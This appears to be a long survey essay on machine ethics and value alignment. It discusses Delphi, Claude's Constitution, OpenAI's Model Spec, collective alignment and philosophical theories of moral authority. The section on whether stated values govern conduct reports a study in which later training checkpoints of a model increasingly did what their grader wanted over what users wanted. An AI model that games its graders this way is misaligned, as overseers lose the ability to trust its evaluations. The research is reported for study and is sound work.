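*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model trained specifically to give moral verdicts. The model takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". Its verdicts can change with context. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

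Its verdicts come from the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples that the team assembled from four existing datasets. Paid online workers had supplied the judgements, and the project's first paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), used them "as is". Where the original researchers recorded who the workers were, most were educated, white and American.

There are fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements because the team generated many examples from others. For instance, software turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi learned to reject. The team also combined actions with different contexts and rephrased statements as questions.

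In the main test, Delphi answered 1,000 new examples, and 92.8% of its answers were correct, meaning that at least two of three online workers judged them plausible. GPT-4 scored 79.5% on the same kind of question, but its instructions included no examples, whereas Delphi had trained on examples from the same datasets. GPT-3, an older model, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% once the researchers gave it some examples. The comparison is therefore good evidence that examples help a model predict the verdicts of workers like these, but weak evidence that Delphi understood morality better.

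Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, and 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore have come from treating "have the right" as a description of the world, where poor people's rights often go unprotected.

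Delphi also labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though people there consider it unclean. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to the public website soon got Delphi to produce racist and pro-genocidal statements, and within days the site had a disclaimer.

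### Repairing the crowd's verdicts

Jiang and colleagues tried two repairs. For the first, they took 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid workers to correct the wrong answers. After training on these corrections, the new version rejected 0.7% of the human rights statements, down from 1.3%.

The second repair adds explicit rules. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the program works through these steps:

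1. It paraphrases the event and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each part and paraphrase.
3. It applies rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, such as "do not kill".
4. It marks the pairs of verdicts that contradict each other, and searches for the final verdict that leaves the least contradiction.

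This version did 3.7% better on morally extreme questions that people had written to make Delphi answer wrongly, and 2% worse on ordinary ones. A reader can also see which rule or verdict led to the answer.

Jiang and colleagues prefer learning from many people's examples partly because it reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. The repairs restored some of that influence, because the team decided that unequal answers about human rights were errors and that questions about identity needed more data, and chose to add Gert's principles. These decisions were reasonable, and the team made them because the crowd's verdicts were not good enough.

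They connect the design to the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that one could find moral principles by studying people's judgements of cases. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgements. Vishwanath and Slavkovik cite Lamberti and colleagues' criticism that the Delphi team relied on Rawls but left out what he meant by justice. A count of rejected rights covers only part of what Rawls meant.

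### Description presented as prescription

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better data would not fix the project. They accept that a model could describe what a population thinks, as a survey does. But Delphi's makers called it a model of descriptive ethics while building it to judge any situation a user types in. Talat and colleagues hold that its output is normative whatever the makers intend, because calling an action wrong means saying that people ought not to do it.

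The average of many people's guesses can be accurate. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average was very close to the truth. Anyone can check an ox's weight on a scale, but Talat and colleagues deny that moral judgements can be checked in this way. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn those views as moral common sense.

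A small calculation shows where description turns into prescription. Suppose 60 of 100 workers call an action wrong and 40 call it okay. Training selects the probability *p* of "wrong" that maximises

0.6 log *p* + 0.4 log(1 − *p*),

which is *p* = 0.6. So far, the model describes the workers accurately. But if the program displays only the likeliest verdict, every user will read "it's wrong", and the 40 dissenters will disappear. For a survey, their disagreement is a finding. For a machine that must give one verdict, it is a contradiction to remove.

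Talat and colleagues also object that the data mix morality with other things, so Delphi answers "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you are Mormon and to drinking coffee if you are pregnant. They also argue that nobody is accountable for a verdict on a new case, because the workers never saw the case and the researchers can say that the verdict came from the workers. They conclude that such models close off the debate through which societies revise their ethics, as societies did over slavery.

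Jiang and colleagues (2025) defend Delphi as a prediction of what particular participants would say. They say that they released the judgements without necessarily endorsing them, that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions, and that top-down principles should correct the crowd's prejudices.

This reply would be convincing if Delphi gave answers like "about 60% of the Americans we asked would call this wrong", but its answers leave out the people and the percentage. The team also used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers have used it to steer agents away from harmful actions in text games. In both uses, its predictions serve as the standard of good conduct. This may be justified, since a crowd's verdict on cruelty is usually better than none, but the justification has to come from outside the dataset.

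Talat and colleagues would rather treat models as we treat seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. This works for a system that only translates or sorts documents. It helps less with the daughter's question about the soup, because a chatbot takes some position on her mother's refusal whether it explains the method, refuses or adds a warning. Somebody has to decide what that position should be, and if a company publishes its decision, people can at least hold the company to it.

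### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published its current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It names five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. It is written mainly for Claude to learn from, and it explains its reasons at length.

It gives four priorities, in this order:

1. Be broadly safe, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI.
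2. Be broadly ethical.
3. Follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines.
4. Be genuinely helpful to the people the model works for.

Askell and colleagues want the model to weigh all four priorities together, with higher ones generally dominating. This differs from the strict rankings that some designers build into reward functions, in which lower priorities only break ties. Under their approach, a tiny gain in safety need not outweigh a great loss of helpfulness. The document doesn't specify how much of one priority is worth giving up for another, so the model has to judge when a gain is too small to justify the loss. A few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, are exempt from this weighing.

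Askell and colleagues put oversight above ethics because training is unreliable. A model could end up with harmful values that nobody intended, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. They argue that a good person in the model's position would accept such checks for now. They accept that a model with good values will sometimes defer even when it is right. They still ask the model not to undermine oversight when it is confident in its reasoning, because a model with bad values could be equally confident.

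They generally prefer judgement to rules, although they grant that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Part of their case is empirical. Their current understanding is that a model trained always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this does not help the person, may generalise to caring more about protecting itself than about the user.

Askell and colleagues use "good values" to mean genuine care together with the practical wisdom to act on it, not a fixed list of correct values. They also say that parts of the document may be unclear or contradictory, and ask the model to follow the document's spirit in such cases.

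### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The Model Spec is mainly for people to read, so that they can tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice.

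The core of the document is a chain of command, which gives every instruction a level of authority. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Hard rules come first, and neither the businesses that build on the model nor its users can override them. Most of these rules are prohibitions, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Most of the other rules are defaults that businesses and users can change. For example, a user can ask the model to insult her in fun.

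OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave three goals behind these rules: empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI does not want the model to pursue the benefit of humanity according to its own judgement. It argues that training models to obey or refuse based on the company's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, the model should help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

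That restraint is itself a moral position, though a defensible one. Someone who thinks that helping to sell cigarettes makes a person partly responsible for deaths from smoking will not find the tobacco example neutral. OpenAI partly concedes the point when it says that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values, and gives this as a reason for writing the document.

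The newest version gives the model's own understanding of values a larger role. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values around which the company has reorganised the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the chain of command remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

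| | Claude's Constitution | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | the model | people |
| When considerations conflict | weigh them together, usually with safety first | follow the instruction with more authority |
| Fixed limits | hard constraints | hard rules |
| Left to the model | most decisions within those limits | unclear instructions and cases nobody foresaw |

The daughter's request needs judgement under either document. Askell and colleagues distinguish the people whose instructions the model follows, here the daughter, from those whose interests it should consider, here Annie. The updated Model Spec says the model should be faithful to what the user wants and also show care towards everyone affected. Neither principle settles whether the model should explain how to hide the tablets. The answer may depend on whether Annie is competent, which the daughter has not mentioned.

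### Asking the public

Both companies have also sought values from people outside their staff. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support across groups of like-minded voters, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on the result.

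About half of the ideas in the public's principles overlapped with the constitution Anthropic was using at the time. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on them showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. But the method left out statements that divided the voters, so it gave the least guidance on the questions where a company most needs it.

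*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces a method for divisive questions. The method produces a moral graph, a network in which each arrow points from one value to another that people consider wiser in a given situation.

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how a model should answer a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion. It keeps asking until it can describe what she would pay attention to in making such a choice.
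2. Participants read stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and say whether that person became wiser.
3. If enough of them agree, the graph gains an arrow between the two values.

They tried this with 500 Americans. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if it ranked other people's values above their own. In the soup case, the daughter might start from "keep her safe" and come to think it wiser to ask what her mother is afraid of. A vote on whether to hide the tablets would not have produced that option. But the method depends on a language model to put people's values into words, and a participant may accept a flattering description of what she said.

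OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from the company's existing Model Spec. More than 1,000 people from many countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those the spec implied. The two mostly matched. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and declined the rest. In March 2026, the company still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it was investing in.

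In their projects, both companies took advice from the public but made the decisions themselves, as is usual in a consultation. This meant that the public had the most influence where following its advice required the company to give up the least.

### Whether stated values govern conduct

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not yet fully follow its document. Training can lag behind a revision, can teach the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then fail in a new situation.

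A model cannot simply obey a written statement of values where the text is ambiguous or contradicts itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate principles, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' behaviour diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests, and high divergence was a good predictor of a contradiction or ambiguity in the written specification.

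Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that the same model could show quite different values when it answered multiple-choice questions and when it carried out tasks. Their benchmark, *Agent-ValueBench*, has 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks. Each task contains an unstated conflict between two values and comes with two reference solutions, one for each value. Another language model scores how closely the agent's actions follow each value, using criteria that psychologists have checked.

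The models resembled one another. On moral foundations theory, loyalty scored highest on average (8.01), followed by care (6.35), fairness (6.11), authority (5.25) and purity (5.04). On an inventory of 14 everyday values, privacy ranked last or second to last for 13 of the models and third from last for the other. A family that wanted its care agent to respect Annie's privacy would have reason to worry about that result. However, it comes from invented tasks, and the score depends on how the criteria define respecting privacy.

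Values also shifted with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh among the values on one list under a basic harness and second under a harness called OpenClaw, though the model itself was unchanged. The effect was hard to predict because the same harness could strengthen a value in one model and weaken it in another.

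Dong and colleagues then tried to impose a new ranking of five moral values on three agents. Instructions in the prompt put an average of 1.3 of the five values in their intended places, while a "skill", a set of instructions embedded in the harness, put 3.7 in place. The comparison somewhat favours skills, because the researchers counted the best harness for each agent but tested prompts only in the basic one. Even so, whoever writes the skill can apparently reorder an agent's priorities without retraining it. The study did not test whether agents obeyed a company's constitution, but it suggests that a good constitution and a well-trained model are not enough to determine how an agent behaves.

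Training can also work against the document. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. If this also happens in ordinary training, a model could learn to satisfy whoever scores its honesty or care, and behave well mainly where it expects a score. Tests of good conduct would then be least informative about how the model behaves when nobody checks.

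### What ordinary language adds and leaves open

The smart home that would not evacuate failed because a value of −1 for lighting interacted with a formal condition about means and ends. A language model that reads "get people out if there is a fire" is unlikely to make that mistake, because its training text includes many descriptions of people turning on lights and leaving burning buildings. People writing in ordinary language can also use words such as "undignified" without listing the acts they cover, and can explain the reason for a rule, which helps in cases they did not foresee. Annie's daughter could read either company's document and object to a paragraph, which few people could do with a page of deontic logic.

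In return, designers can no longer prove how the system will behave. A model checker could go through every comparison that the Asimov robot might make, but no program can list everything a language model might interpret "care" as requiring. As Badea and Artus argued, every rule needs interpretation, and here the interpretation comes from the training text and the ratings. The meaning of the published values therefore depends on other values that nobody has written down. Two companies could publish the same sentence about respecting autonomy and sell chatbots that answer the daughter differently.

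OpenAI compares its document to a written constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases to make its meaning definite, so the document includes worked examples. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A useful example would be close to the soup case, with a mother who may not be competent, a frightened daughter and a tablet that matters. The employee who wrote the approved answer would have to decide how much Annie's refusal counts, and the model would apply that decision to similar cases the employee will never see.

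## Whether collected values have moral authority

The employee who writes the approved answer to the soup case could first ask ten thousand people whether it is right to hide tablets in a mother's food. She would then know what they think, but she could still wonder whether they are right. The argument that she needs more than their answers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Elicitation shows what some people value, choose or approve of.
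2. The fact that people value, choose or approve of something does not by itself settle whether it is right.
3. Elicited values therefore need a further premise before they can settle what a machine ought to do.

Premise 1 covers surveys, observations of nurses, corrections from a moral judge and ratings of a chatbot's answers, because they all produce facts about people. Premise 2 goes back to Hume, who complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step.

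Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, make this point against value alignment. They use the philosopher Daniel Singer's version, which says that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion. The word "relevantly" excludes conclusions that contain the word "ought" but give no guidance. For example, from "Annie refused her pill", it follows that either Annie refused her pill or the robot ought to call the nurse, because an "or" statement is true whenever one part of it is.

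Designers can close the gap by adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid but ask what justifies the new premise. More facts about people cannot justify it, because the same gap would open again.

Surveys are still useful. In some places, drivers expect others to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap, and they make room. Elsewhere, the same manoeuvre causes accidents. Kim and colleagues point out that a designer has to study drivers' expectations to know which kind of place a car is in. A survey can establish this fact but not the principle that makes it matter, which in their example is that one should do the most good.

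### A community that endorses an injustice

Suppose a care company surveys a town where 90% of adults sincerely believe that a married woman may refuse medicine only if her husband agrees. Clara, a competent married woman in the town, refuses a pill that her husband wants her to take. A robot that had learned the town's values would give it to her anyway.

Better elicitation would not help Clara. If the company asked more people, repeated its questions and watched the town's nurses, it would only become more certain of the rule. Most of the wives may support the rule too. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to accept their deprivation and want less than they are entitled to. People in this town would not provide suitable training, but Knoks and Slavkovik complain that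 the standard way to make reinforcement learners moral is to let people train them without asking whether what those people provide is suitable.

The obvious remedy is to leave out the prejudiced answers. Like choosing which nurses to copy, this requires a standard for judging them, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* argues that the trainers should state and justify theirs. One of its examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because its designers had picked well-behaved pedestrians, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people. In an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson similarly says that people are not ideal beings and that designers should not build all human values into machines.

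A relativist would object that the town's rule is not unjust, because what is right in a town is whatever the town endorses. But "a machine ought to follow whatever its town endorses" is itself a moral claim, and no survey of the town can establish it. Relativism also implies that a woman who campaigns against the rule is wrong until she has won over the majority.

Philosophers have proposed several premises that could connect what people value with what is right. Each would have a designer collect something different.

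| Proposed premise | What the designer would collect |
|---|---|
| Careful judgements are evidence of moral facts | Considered judgements, the reasons for them and any signs of bias |
| What is right is what people would want if they were better informed | People's preferences before and after they learn the relevant facts, and which of their own desires they wish they did not have |
| People may rely on principles and judgements that fit together after revision | Principles, verdicts on cases, people's confidence in each, and the effects of acting on them |
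| Machines ought to follow principles chosen by a fair procedure | Principles that people with different outlooks can accept, or their votes |

### Moral facts

A moral realist thinks that some actions are right or wrong whatever anyone believes about them. On this view, the town is mistaken. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths to mathematical ones: a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who follow a correct proof will reach the same result. Realism also fits the way people talk about changing their minds. A man who comes to reject the rule about wives will say he used to be wrong, whereas a strict relativist would have to say the rule used to be right.

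Anderson and Anderson's GenEth, which learns principles from ethicists, fits this view. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* traces their approach to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are evidence for ethics, much as observations are for science.

However, it is unclear how anyone could check an ethicist's judgement the way scientists check their instruments. Kim and colleagues cite research in which professional ethicists' judgements were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. To show that ethicists are more reliable, someone would already have to know the right answers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, add that every theory of moral knowledge faces serious objections. If a machine discovered a moral truth that everyone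 had missed, people would have to take it on faith.

A realist can answer that researchers can find errors without a complete list of right answers. If an ethicist's verdict on a case changes with the order in which she reads the cases, at least one of her verdicts is unreliable. Researchers could discard such judgements and trust the rest more. This would remove some mistakes, but the town's belief about wives is stable, so it would pass the test.

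Kim and colleagues try to avoid relying on anyone's intuitions. Their 2018 paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts machines that imitate people with machines anchored in ethical principles. Their 2021 paper takes its principles from a tradition that goes back to Kant and derives ethics from the logic of acting for reasons. One principle requires that you can rationally believe your reasons would still apply if everyone with the same reasons acted as you do. Suppose you steal a watch because you want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would improve their security and you could no longer get away with it, so the theft is wrong. A designer could ask shopkeepers how they would respond to widespread theft, but would not need to ask anyone whether theft is wrong.

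Another of their principles forbids interfering with someone's ethical plans without her informed consent. This would protect Clara, who plans to go without the pill. Kim and colleagues usefully show how a designer could combine a justified principle with survey data, but they say they do not try to defend their principles in this paper, and refer readers to the philosophical literature.

*Against Coercion* notes that a machine that really tracked moral facts would follow them even if its designers disliked the result.

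### What people would want if they knew more

Ideal observer theories define a right action as one that a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. Related theories appeal to what people themselves would want if they were better informed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known version for AI. It gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond he wants.

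Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent AI should extend this idea to all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) presents this as an alternative to programming in a particular moral theory.

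Yudkowsky named several ways the prediction can go wrong. "Spread" means someone's future wishes are too unpredictable to rely on, and "muddle" means they contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. He suggested that a strong and clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, and that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Later in the same essay, he doubted whether such rules belonged in the initial design.

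This proposal could help Clara. Many people in her town may support the rule because they believe women cannot understand medical advice, and they might stop supporting it if they learned otherwise. Yudkowsky wanted his method to anticipate such moral progress, because people once regarded slavery as normal and harmless, and later generations may think some present practice is as bad as we now think slavery was.

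Better information might not change what people ultimately want. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and efficient reasoning are compatible with any aim, including harming others. A husband who simply wants to control his wife would use better information to control her more effectively. Kant, Derek Parfit and others reply that reason also rules out some aims, such as devoting your life to counting blades of grass while your health and friendships decline. Gabriel finds this idea of reason too contested to build on, since even its supporters disagree about which aims it requires.

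Yudkowsky has a different answer. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The extrapolated Fred would be horrified by the plan, so an AI that killed Steve would not be helping Fred. This works because Fred already has an ideal that conflicts with his desire. A husband whose ideal is to be stricter with his wife has no such conflict. The wives' extrapolated wishes might block him, but that depends on how the designers weigh disagreement. Yudkowsky also observes that any moral argument people find convincing comes from a human mind, so his method would take it into account. This ensures that the AI would consider the case for treating wives as equals, but not that the case would prevail.

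Nobody can run the full procedure, but a designer could approximate it by giving people relevant facts and asking them again, as long as she accepted their answer. Yudkowsky sets this limit for dealings between humans, saying that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He makes an exception for a very powerful AI, which he thinks should not grant a disastrous wish just because someone insists. The limit seems right for an ordinary care robot. Without it, Annie's daughter could justify hiding the tablets by saying that a better-informed Annie would want them.

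### Fitting principles and judgements together

Reflective equilibrium is the mutual adjustment of principles and verdicts on cases, all of which are open to revision. It does not require anyone to predict what an idealised person would think. Its defenders can point out that science works in much the same way, since a surprising result may lead researchers to reject either the theory or the measurement.

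Besides the algorithm for allocating kidneys, Awad and colleagues describe a hospital that has too few beds and ventilators during an epidemic. Machine learning could analyse past decisions and reveal factors that influenced the clinicians but are not in the official policy. Some of these might be sound criteria and others prejudices. Ethicists and clinicians, with advice from the public, would decide which were which and then revise the policy.

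The main objection is that unjust beliefs can also be consistent with one another. Suppose a program finds that three beliefs in Clara's town cannot all be true, and drops the one people are least confident about. The table compares her town with a neighbouring one.

| Belief | Confidence in Clara's town | Confidence in the next town |
|---|---|---|
| A competent adult may refuse treatment without anyone's agreement | 80% | 80% |
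| Married women are competent adults | 90% | 90% |
| A married woman may refuse only if her husband agrees | 95% | 60% |
| What the program gives up | the general right to refuse | the rule about husbands |

Both towns end up with consistent beliefs. Clara's town gets there by keeping the unjust rule and restricting the right to refuse, perhaps to men and unmarried women. Awad and colleagues describe a process that continues until the formal principles cohere with people's "quantified representative moral intuitions", which in Clara's town support the husbands.

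Defenders reply that people should consider rival moral theories, arguments from outsiders and evidence about effects, as well as the town's current beliefs. Clinic records might show that wives whose refusals were ignored suffered more side effects, and this could reduce confidence in the rule from 95% to below 80%. This is an advantage over a survey, in which people never confront such evidence. But the process does not guarantee that they will reach the right answer, and designers have to decide which outside arguments to include and when to stop.

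### Fair procedures

Gabriel thinks that designers should stop looking for the true moral theory. He doubts that any existing theory contains the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters could not convince everyone by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different views about how to live. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on the rest, which could amount to domination. He therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements, and considers three ways to find them:

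- An overlapping consensus consists of principles that people with different outlooks accept for their own reasons. Human rights are his main example, since some people support them because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare.
- A veil of ignorance, an idea from John Rawls, asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their position in society.
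- Social choice combines people's actual views, for example by voting.

The choice between them matters to Clara. A vote in her town would keep the rule, but someone behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be a wife, would probably reject it. Human rights would probably protect her as well. Gabriel says that designers may have to build in limits against oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them.

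Fairness gives values a different kind of authority than truth does. A person who loses a fair trial may have reason to accept the verdict even if she thinks the court made a mistake. Similarly, Annie could accept a robot's rule that she would not have chosen, because she had a fair say in it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that people should have such a say because they have a right to help shape technologies that profoundly affect them, and because nobody has a monopoly on the truth.

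However, the methods Gabriel draws on start from the premise that people are free and equal, which Clara's town denies. The husbands could complain that he has built the conclusion into the procedure. He could reply that he never promised to do without moral premises, and that this one requires much less agreement than a complete moral theory. It is also hard to see how a procedure that ignored half the town could be fair to everyone in it. This defends the premise well, but on moral grounds that the husbands may reject.

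Actual agreement is also more limited than it appears. Gabriel discusses a study of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus. Human rights have a similar problem. People widely accept rights against violence, but these do not specify which goals a machine should pursue. Rights to goods such as health care would provide more guidance but have less support.

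### The regress of sources

Each of these proposals relies on values it does not supply. A realist has to decide whose judgements count as careful. Yudkowsky chose the conditions under which people's wishes count, and Gabriel chose equality as a starting point. If a designer justifies her source of values by some standard, a critic can ask what justifies that standard. The designer can then give further standards indefinitely, argue in a circle, or stop at something she does not justify.

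This would be fatal if nobody could reasonably accept a moral claim before completing the whole chain of justification, but people do not meet that requirement for other kinds of claims. Someone who doubts her eyesight can have an optician check it, but she has to use her senses to consult the optician. Her initial trust in her senses is reasonable because later experience could show that it was wrong. Yudkowsky takes a similar view of his own proposal. He writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so programmers have to choose a starting point, but he wants the AI to be able to replace it if humanity would prefer another.

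The comparison with eyesight is weak in one respect. If you misjudge a step, you fall, whatever you believe about steps, but nothing comparable shows a town that its rule is unjust. The only sign that something is wrong may be another moral judgement, such as Clara's objection, which people can also dismiss. The regress therefore seems to be a normal part of moral inquiry, as long as objections from outside the current standard can change that standard.

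Circularity becomes vicious when the same source is used both to supply the values and to validate them. Kim and colleagues argue that it would be circular to learn ethical principles from data when designers need those principles to judge whether the data are good. A company would make this mistake if it trained Clara's robot on the town's verdicts and then tested it on more of them. The robot might score 99%, but that would be no evidence about whether Clara's refusal should count.

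Giving a rule to a machine makes it easier for people to stop asking whether the rule is right. A nurse who enforces a rule for years can begin to doubt it when she sees a patient cry, but a robot with a fixed reward function will keep enforcing it until somebody changes the function.

### Uncertainty between moral theories

A designer who cannot settle on one moral theory can take the values that several theories assign and weight each by her credence in that theory. Suppose she considers a traditional view, on which the robot should obey Clara's husband, and an equal view, on which Clara decides for herself. She scores a violation of Clara's autonomy at −10 on the equal view because she thinks it is a grave wrong if that view is true.

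| Action | Value on the traditional view | Value on the equal view | Expected value if the equal view has a 30% chance | Expected value if it has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Clara the pill | 1 | −10 | 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 | 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Respect her refusal | −1 | 1 | −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4 | −0.95 + 0.05 = −0.9 |

At 30%, the robot respects Clara's refusal even though the designer thinks the traditional view is more likely to be true. This improves on following the majority, because a serious minority concern can decide the case. Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to prefer actions that people can reverse, such as waiting for a doctor.

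The result changes when the equal view's probability falls below about 15%, so the designer needs a reason for choosing 30% over 5%. If she takes the probability from a survey of the town, she may well get 5%, and the robot will give Clara the pill. If she leaves the equal view off her list, its probability is zero, and no argument for it can help Clara. She also needs a source for the −10, because the two theories may have no common scale. Gabriel adds that even someone who weighs theories carefully has to justify the result to people who reasonably assign different probabilities.

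### When some error will remain

If no source of values is certain, designers also need to limit the damage when they choose badly. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that robots that keep learning can never be fully aligned. The people who choose the values may not represent everyone, they may leave out something important, values change, and engineers may fail to capture them. Van Lier and colleagues therefore ask when the remaining risk of harm is acceptable. They give three conditions:

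- Designers must limit the risk. A small chance of an irreversible catastrophe may be unacceptable, while frequent failures may be tolerable if people can easily repair them.
- They must be able to justify it publicly, taking into account who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain redress.
- They must be able to revise their assessment. Playground equipment that was once safe can now burn children on very hot days, so its assessment has to change.

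In practice, they would introduce robots in stages. Engineers would first test what a robot can do, and a group of experts would decide where it may work. An organisation such as a hospital would then try the robot under supervision before anyone could have one at home.

Van Lier and colleagues also separate social acceptance from ethical acceptability. A majority may accept a technology because the people it harms lack information or alternatives. In Clara's town, a robot that obeys husbands matches the community's values perfectly, so an inspector who looked only for departures from those values would find nothing wrong. Asking who bears the risk would reveal that wives take the pills while husbands give the consent. That question comes from Van Lier and colleagues' own moral standard, not from anyone's survey answers. The standard is a good one, but a panel of experts from the town might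 apply it badly.

### Doubts about moral machines

Some sceptics doubt that a machine could act on moral reasons, however well designers choose its values. In *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff argues that present and foreseeable AI systems do not have moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life". Wittgenstein's phrase refers roughly to the shared practices that give human words and actions their meaning. On this view, a robot can store the sentence "Annie is frightened", but her fear is not a reason for the robot in the way it is for her nurse.

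This conclusion leaves the question of authority open. "What the robot ought to do" can mean what its designers ought to make it do, and they do share our form of life. Kim and colleagues treat driverless cars this way, counting the software's designer as the agent whose reasons matter.

Graff also argues, more practically, that we cannot trust AI systems to be "functionally moral" across a wide range of situations. A functionally moral machine responds to the morally important features of a situation, even if it has no moral reasons. Graff thinks AI systems lack the skill of noticing these features, and that nobody can write this skill down as rules. Language models pick up on fear and confusion in many settings without explicit rules, so they may seem to be a counterexample. But Dong and colleagues found that the software around a model could reorder its values, which supports caution about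 trusting it everywhere. Graff thinks functionally moral systems may be feasible in limited domains, and developed numeric default logic to help build them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins question whether anyone needs moral machines. A machine can work in a morally serious setting without making moral decisions. For example, the AI system Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator about signs of a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. To prevent injuries, they recommend safety features and restrictions on where people use a machine, as with lawnmowers and chainsaws. They add that machines could be better moral reasoners than people only if there were a known standard of moral truth, and that people may lose the skill of making moral decisions if they leave those decisions to machines. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning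 skills.

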